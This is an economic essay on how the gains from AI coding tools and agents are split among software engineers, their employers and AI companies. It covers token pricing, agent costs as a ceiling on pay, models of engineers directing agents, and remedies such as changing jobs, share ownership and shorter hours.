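Suppose the newest model is worth $2,000 a month to an engineer's employer, and an older one is worth $1,500 and costs $100. The older model would leave the employer $1,400 ahead, so the employer will pay at most $600 for the newest and keep at least $1,400 of its value. When a rival releases an equally good model, the newest model loses its advantage, and the two companies can undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model. The same rule limited Ann's pay for the photo app.

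The cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, which fits this account. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring its price down. Rivals follow closely, with the best models that people can download and run on a home computer a year or less behind the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

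The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks free models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies' own models also get cheaper at any given level of performance (Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). Even if he is right, the leading companies still compete with one another on price, and OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts.

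Bills rise mostly because engineers move to the newest model, whose price falls much less than the price of last year's performance, and give it more to do. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Claude Code rereads whole files and the conversation history at every step, so longer and more automated sessions use many more tokens. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. At that price, $13 pays for 1.3 million tokens read or 260,000 written.

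Anthropic's accounts show that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. That was only 3% to 4% of the roughly $17.6 billion that revenue would otherwise have been, in a quarter when the typical price of a fixed level of performance would have almost halved. The newest model can keep a high price as long as it is noticeably better than the alternatives, so a toolmaker has to keep spending on the next one to earn the premium.

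Customers may also be becoming more careful. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of both September and November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). But Anthropic's had risen to a rate of $81 billion a year by early November (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026), so customers may only have been switching to Anthropic.

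### Is AI access part of an engineer's pay?

An allowance like Apple's, often called a token budget, looks a little like pay, because it can be worth more than a bonus and engineers care about it. In a December 2026 survey, many developers said they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise in 2027 (Hale 2026, *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*). The survey respondents didn't have to give up a real raise, but developers in METR's trial did give up paid tasks to avoid working without AI.

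For an engineer on $200,000, a 10% raise is $20,000 before tax. If the engineer took the AI instead and used it as much as the average Claude Code user, it would cost the employer $3,000 a year, which is less than the raise. The raise would be cheaper if the engineer used $46,000 of AI a year.

Whether the engineer would be better off depends on who gets the time saved. Danish developers reported saving 7% of their working time, which is worth $14,000 a year at this salary. The engineer would keep the same amount from the raise if tax took 30% of it. An engineer who can spend the saved time as they like would therefore do about equally well either way. But if the employer expects 7% more work in return, the engineer has given up $14,000 for a tool that mainly benefits the employer.

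Most employers buy AI for the same reason they buy laptops, to get more work done. The employer decides which tool to buy and how much of it an engineer may use, and the engineer can't spend the money on rent or take it to the next job. Apple's cut shows the difference. A company that reduced salaries by a third would lose many of its staff, but it can reduce an AI allowance by a third as an ordinary saving. A token budget is therefore mainly a cost that the employer subtracts before the surplus is divided, and the money goes to the toolmaker.

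AI access can still be partly income for engineers. Some enjoy the work more with AI, and practice with the newest tools may help them get their next job. Economists would look for evidence in salaries. If engineers accept lower pay from employers that offer generous AI access, the access replaces money those employers would otherwise have to offer. The candidates on Hired.com would give up about 12% of their asking salary for a much more attractive employer, so giving up 10% for AI access is not absurd. But the Hired.com figure covers everything that made an employer attractive, and the survey asked developers what they would choose, not what they had accepted.

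An engineer deciding between two such offers could ask whether the employer would still provide the AI if it didn't raise output. If the employer wouldn't, it is already buying the AI for its own benefit, and the engineer has no reason to give up a raise for it.

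## What could change the split as AI does more of the work?

When AI agents can do a task as well as an engineer, the price of an agent limits what employers will pay an engineer for it. Until agents can do the whole job, engineers may earn more for the parts that remain, especially if they can direct many agents. Of the several ways employees can claim a larger share of the gains, making it easier to change jobs has the best evidence.

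### The price of an agent as a ceiling on pay

An engineer who earns $200,000 a year costs about $4,000 for each working week. Suppose an agent can do one of her week-long tasks for $300. The argument that this caps her pay has three premises:

1. The agent does the task as well as she does.
2. Any employer can buy as much of the agent's work as it wants at that price.
3. No employer pays a person more for a task than the cheapest equivalent costs.

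If all three are true, nobody will pay her more than $300 for that task, however much the software is worth. Competition between employers doesn't help her, because rival employers can buy the agent too.

The last two premises are close to the truth, since AI companies sell their agents to anyone. The first is in dispute. The Remote Labor Index tests it on 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, data analyses, videos and small games. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. Within eight months Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports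 a November 2026 score of 41.3% for that model, about twice that of the other leading models.

Long projects are no safer from automation than short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects in the index that had taken professionals longer, although longer coding tasks do tend to be harder for AI.

An agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time still leaves work for people. Somebody has to check the result, and an engineer has to do the task when the agent fails. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p the agent's success rate and h the time spent on checking, as a share of the time the whole task would take an engineer. Trying the agent first is cheaper than giving the task to an engineer only if the engineer's pay for it is above:

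ceiling = c / (p − h)

The table applies this to the week-long task, with c at $300, assuming that checking catches every failure and that a failed attempt is useless.

| Agent's success rate | No checking | Half a day of checking | Two days of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.3% | $726 | $958 | $23,077 |
| 80% | $375 | $429 | $750 |
| 100% | $300 | $333 | $500 |

An engineer who costs $4,000 a week is safe only in the top right-hand corner, where the agent often fails and its work is slow to check. If agents become more reliable, or AI takes over the checking, the ceiling falls quickly.

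Freelancers on the index may already be under this ceiling. They charged an average of $633 for 28.9 hours of work, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. At $150 an attempt and a 15.8% success rate, the ceiling was $949, excluding the cost of checking, which is well above the freelancers' average price. At a 41.3% success rate, it would be $363. That is still above the median project price of $200, so a person remains cheaper for many small jobs.

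The index is a rough guide to engineers' work. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the part of a program that runs on servers, because judges couldn't easily evaluate it in a web browser. Freelance projects also come with a complete brief, whereas employees have to know their company's code and customers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

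The ceiling also applies to a task, not to a person. An engineer whose week-long task now costs $300 can spend the week on something else. She earns less if there is too little other work, or if everyone who used to do such tasks competes for it.

### Engineers who direct many agents

A more hopeful view is that agents will let the best engineers' skill reach much further, as copying did for the photo app in Rosen's theory. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a firm in which workers attempt tasks and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. Every question uses some of that expert's limited time. When agents replace the workers, the best people can spend all their time on problems the agents can't solve.

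In a competitive market, someone who directs agents earns:

pay = number of agents × (share of tasks the person can solve − share the agents can solve)

Suppose a year of successfully solved tasks is worth $100,000, agents solve 42.5% of their tasks, and each question takes Ann half as long as a task. The agents fail 57.5% of their tasks, so each one takes up about 29% of her time and she can direct 3.5 of them. If she can solve 99% of tasks, she adds 56.5 percentage points to what each agent achieves, and she earns $197,000.

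The table shows how Ann and Ben, who can solve 85%, fare as the agents improve. I calculated it from the model using the settings in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations.

| | Agents Ann can direct | Ann earns | Ben earns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | $150,000 | $100,000 | 1.5:1 |
| Agents solve 42.5% of tasks | 3.5 | $197,000 | $148,000 | 1.3:1 |
| Agents solve 85% of tasks | 13.3 | $187,000 | $85,000 | 2.2:1 |

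Ann and Ben both gain from weak agents. Once the agents are as good as Ben, he adds nothing to their work and earns only what an agent would produce in his place. Ann's lead over him grows, although she earns slightly less than before the agents improved. In this version of the model, the people who know most gain unless AI can solve everything, in which case they lose too.

Ide and Talamàs assume that employers can see exactly how much each person knows. Real employers can't, which is the main reason engineers' pay is so much more equal than their output. The gap in pay may therefore widen less than the model predicts, unless directing AI agents makes ability easier to see.

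AI may also take over directing agents. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand, on engineering work that lasts for days. An engineer would then direct one lead agent, and being good at managing many would be less of an advantage.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, expect automation to narrow pay gaps between similar workers. They argue that employers target jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because automating those jobs saves the most. Suppose Ann earns $200,000 and Ben earns $150,000, but each could earn only $150,000 elsewhere. An AI agent that could do either job for $170,000 a year would save money only if it replaced Ann. If she then has to take a job at $150,000, the pay gap between them disappears.

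The two theories disagree partly because they explain high pay differently. Agents make Ann more valuable if she earns more because she can solve problems that nobody else can, but if she earns more because she has a good employer or a strong bargaining position, they give the firm a reason to automate her work.

### The work that agents can't do

Even engineers who don't direct anyone could gain if AI takes over only part of their job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that people can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and that automation makes it more valuable to do those tasks well.

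Suppose a program would be worth $800,000 a year if its design and its code were both perfect, and its actual value is:

value = $800,000 × quality of design × quality of code

Suppose an engineer has 40 hours a week for design and code, and reaches full quality on either task only by giving it all 40. If she splits her time equally, each task reaches 50% quality and the program is worth $200,000. If an agent takes over the code and also reaches 50%, she can spend all 40 hours on design, which reaches 100%, and the program is worth $400,000. Even an agent that reached only 30% on the code would raise the program's value to $240,000.

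This is why Gans and Goldfarb think the usual measures of AI exposure overstate job losses. Those measures add up the tasks AI could do, as if each task mattered separately. When tasks are interdependent, the effect on jobs depends on which ones remain and whether they limit the result. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together, so gradual improvements in AI can lead to sudden changes in how people work.

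But a more valuable task raises pay only if few people can do it. If every engineer who used to write code now competes to do design, employers don't have to share the extra $200,000. AI may also soon take over the remaining task. At one company, AI came to review most pull requests in under a year, even though review had looked like the scarce human step in 2026.

### If AI could do all the work

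Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to pay in the end, if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He finds that people still earn something, because computing power has other uses, and a person who does a task frees some of it:

pay = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do the person's work

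Suppose a unit of computing produces $1, the economy has 100 units, and it would take 50 units to do all the work that people do. Output is $150, and workers get $50, or a third. When computing grows to 950 units, output is $1,000 and workers still get $50, which is now 5%. As computing grows without limit, the labour share approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

A general fall in the cost of AI doesn't by itself lower pay in this model. If AI needs half as much computing for every task, a person's work is worth half as much computing, but each unit of computing produces twice as much. Engineers lose if the cost of using AI falls faster for programming than for producing the food and housing they buy. That seems likely for some years, since AI is much better at writing programs than at building houses.

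Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing as they used to. He assumes that markets are competitive and that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If data centres bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone might not be able to afford them, though Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply.

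Workers as a group can also gain while engineers lose. Engineers may earn a premium while programming is one of the few things that AI can't fully do, but Restrepo shows that this premium disappears when AI takes over their last task. Pay adjusts gradually if the economy is short of computing power, but drops suddenly if computing power is plentiful and automation is limited only by what AI can do. The same engineer can therefore earn a premium at first and face a ceiling on pay later.

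In the shorter run, pay can rise even as the labour share falls, if output per worker grows enough to offset the smaller share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise average pay in all 12 rich countries they studied.

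The estimate is less solid than the principle because it depends on the unit used to measure capital, and the true effect can't. In the simplest version of their formula, a lower labour share raises pay if the labour share times the logarithm of capital per hour worked is more than 1. With a labour share of 0.6 and $240 of capital per hour, the product is 3.3, so pay rises. If we measure the same capital as 0.24 thousand dollars, the logarithm is negative, so pay falls.

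Autor and Kausik also assume that better technology causes the fall in the labour share. If employers instead lower it by using their market power, Autor and Kausik expect pay to fall. So a falling labour share is bad for engineers mainly when they have few other places to work.

### Who should get the gain?

The Tech Workers Coalition's *If you're 10x more productive with AI* (2026) argues that engineers who produce more for the same pay are being exploited more. In its example, a worker produces €5 of value and receives €2, and the owner, who did none of the work, keeps €3. With AI the worker produces €50 and still receives €2, so the owner keeps €48. The Coalition doubts that AI often makes people ten times as productive, but thinks that those who believe it should ask where the money went.

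The example leaves out the toolmaker's fee and assumes that customers pay ten times as much for ten times the output. If competition cut the price by 90%, the worker's output would again sell for €5 and the owner would gain nothing. A tenfold gain is also far above the average. With 13.7% more finished work, the worker would produce €5.69, and the owner's part would rise from €3 to €3.69 before paying for the tool.

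Employers argue that the gains should go to those who pay for the tools and bear the risk. They say the engineer's skill and effort haven't changed, so the extra output comes from the tool the employer bought. Suppose a company spends $24,000 a year on AI for each of 100 engineers and gets 5% more software from each, worth $15,000 per engineer. It loses $900,000, and the engineers' salaries stay the same. An employer that bears such losses can reasonably claim the gains when a tool works. The engineers also agreed to their salaries freely.

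This justifies a good return on the tool, but not necessarily the whole surplus. If the company expected to earn back its $24,000 with a reasonable profit, it would buy the tool even if engineers got the rest. Engineers bear some of the risk too, because they may lose their jobs if the tool works too well. The argument also doesn't match what happens in practice, since the Danish workers who took up AI without their employer's encouragement received the smallest share of the gain.

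How freely an engineer agreed to a salary depends on what other jobs were available. Both sides therefore have reason to care about the engineer's other job options, which are also the factor an engineer can most easily act on.

### Changing jobs

Makridis and Johnston compared American states by how often workers changed jobs between 2016 and 2019, before the new AI tools. The employment growth they link to AI was concentrated in states with high turnover. In states with low turnover it was effectively zero, and the effect on wages was smaller but still present. They conclude that workers share in the gains by moving to newly productive jobs, and that governments should remove obstacles such as unnecessary occupational licences and benefits that people lose when they move.

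High-turnover states may differ in other ways, such as having more new firms, so a law that made changing jobs easier might not bring the same growth. The finding is also about the number of jobs, so it is weaker evidence about what share of the gain each engineer gets.

More direct evidence on engineers' pay comes from Silicon Valley, where companies' secret agreements not to recruit one another's staff lowered pay by about 5.6%. Non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after leaving, similarly restrict job moves, so limiting them should also raise pay. But banning the clauses alone isn't enough, because California's courts had long refused to enforce most of them when the companies made their secret agreements.

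Changing jobs may also be getting harder just as it matters more. In American occupations exposed to AI, direct moves from one job to another have fallen by 29%.

### Owning part of the firm

Owning shares gives engineers part of the profit, whatever they could earn elsewhere. If an employer keeps the whole $130,000 gain from the first section's tool and its engineers own 10% of the company, each of them gains $13,000 without negotiating. In the study of Finnish patents, owners gained much more than employees, although the size of the owners' gain was uncertain.

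Shares in their employer are worth less to engineers if the employer cuts salaries to pay for them, and they bring nothing if customers capture the gain. They are also poor protection against AI, because if AI makes a company's product easy to copy, its engineers may lose their jobs just as their shares lose value. Investors have already marked down software companies because of the risk of copying. Engineers who want protection would do better to own shares in many companies, including suppliers of computing power.

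In the long run Restrepo describes, almost all income goes to the owners of computers, so ownership matters even more. He suggests taxing that income to pay everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Autor and Kausik mention that Norway has done something similar by investing its oil profits in a public fund.

### Bargaining together and working less

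Engineers who bargain as a group can ask for more than any of them could alone, because an employer can't easily replace them all. So far, the evidence that this helps workers get a share of the gains from AI is weak. Collective agreements cover most Danish workers, and chatbots had no detectable effect on their pay, but the chatbots saved so little time that there was little to bargain over.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument also suggests a limit to what engineers can gain by bargaining over pay. If engineers who could earn $150,000 elsewhere bargain their pay up to $200,000, an agent that costs $170,000 becomes worth buying. A pay agreement may therefore speed up automation unless it also covers how the employer introduces AI and what happens to the people it replaces. Agreements that make pay more equal can also drive away the best staff, as happened at the Tunisian banks.

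The Tech Workers Coalition advises engineers to take the gain as shorter hours. An engineer who finishes 13.7% more work per hour can do a 40-hour week's work in about 35 hours. A four-day week at the same pay would need a gain of 25%. Employers can agree to shorter hours without raising their wage bill, though they still have to pay for the tool. Whether engineers can get shorter hours is unclear, since the Korean and Danish surveys differ on whether workers keep the time AI saves them.

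### Starting a firm and pay by result

An engineer who starts a company doesn't depend on an employer to share the gains from higher productivity. AI should make starting a company more attractive by letting a few people build what used to need a large team. A founder with a 5% chance of making $20 million in five years makes an average of $200,000 a year. If AI halves the time needed, the average doubles to $400,000. But AI helps other founders too, and if the extra competition halves the chance of success, the average falls back to $200,000. The surge in new apps that hardly anyone uses suggests that competition for customers has already grown.

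Pay by result is a less risky way for engineers to get paid for what they produce, but AI makes it harder to choose which result to pay for. In the study of GitHub developers, AI users submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases. At $1,000 per pull request, an engineer who used to submit 200 a year would go from earning $200,000 to $500,000. Employers wouldn't keep paying that rate for long, because they would get only 30% more releases.

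Charging a fixed price for a finished project avoids this problem, and many freelancers already do. A freelancer who charges $633 for a project and uses AI to finish it in 10 hours instead of 29 earns $63 an hour instead of $22. The higher rate lasts until clients learn how little time the work takes or find they can buy it from an AI agent for less.
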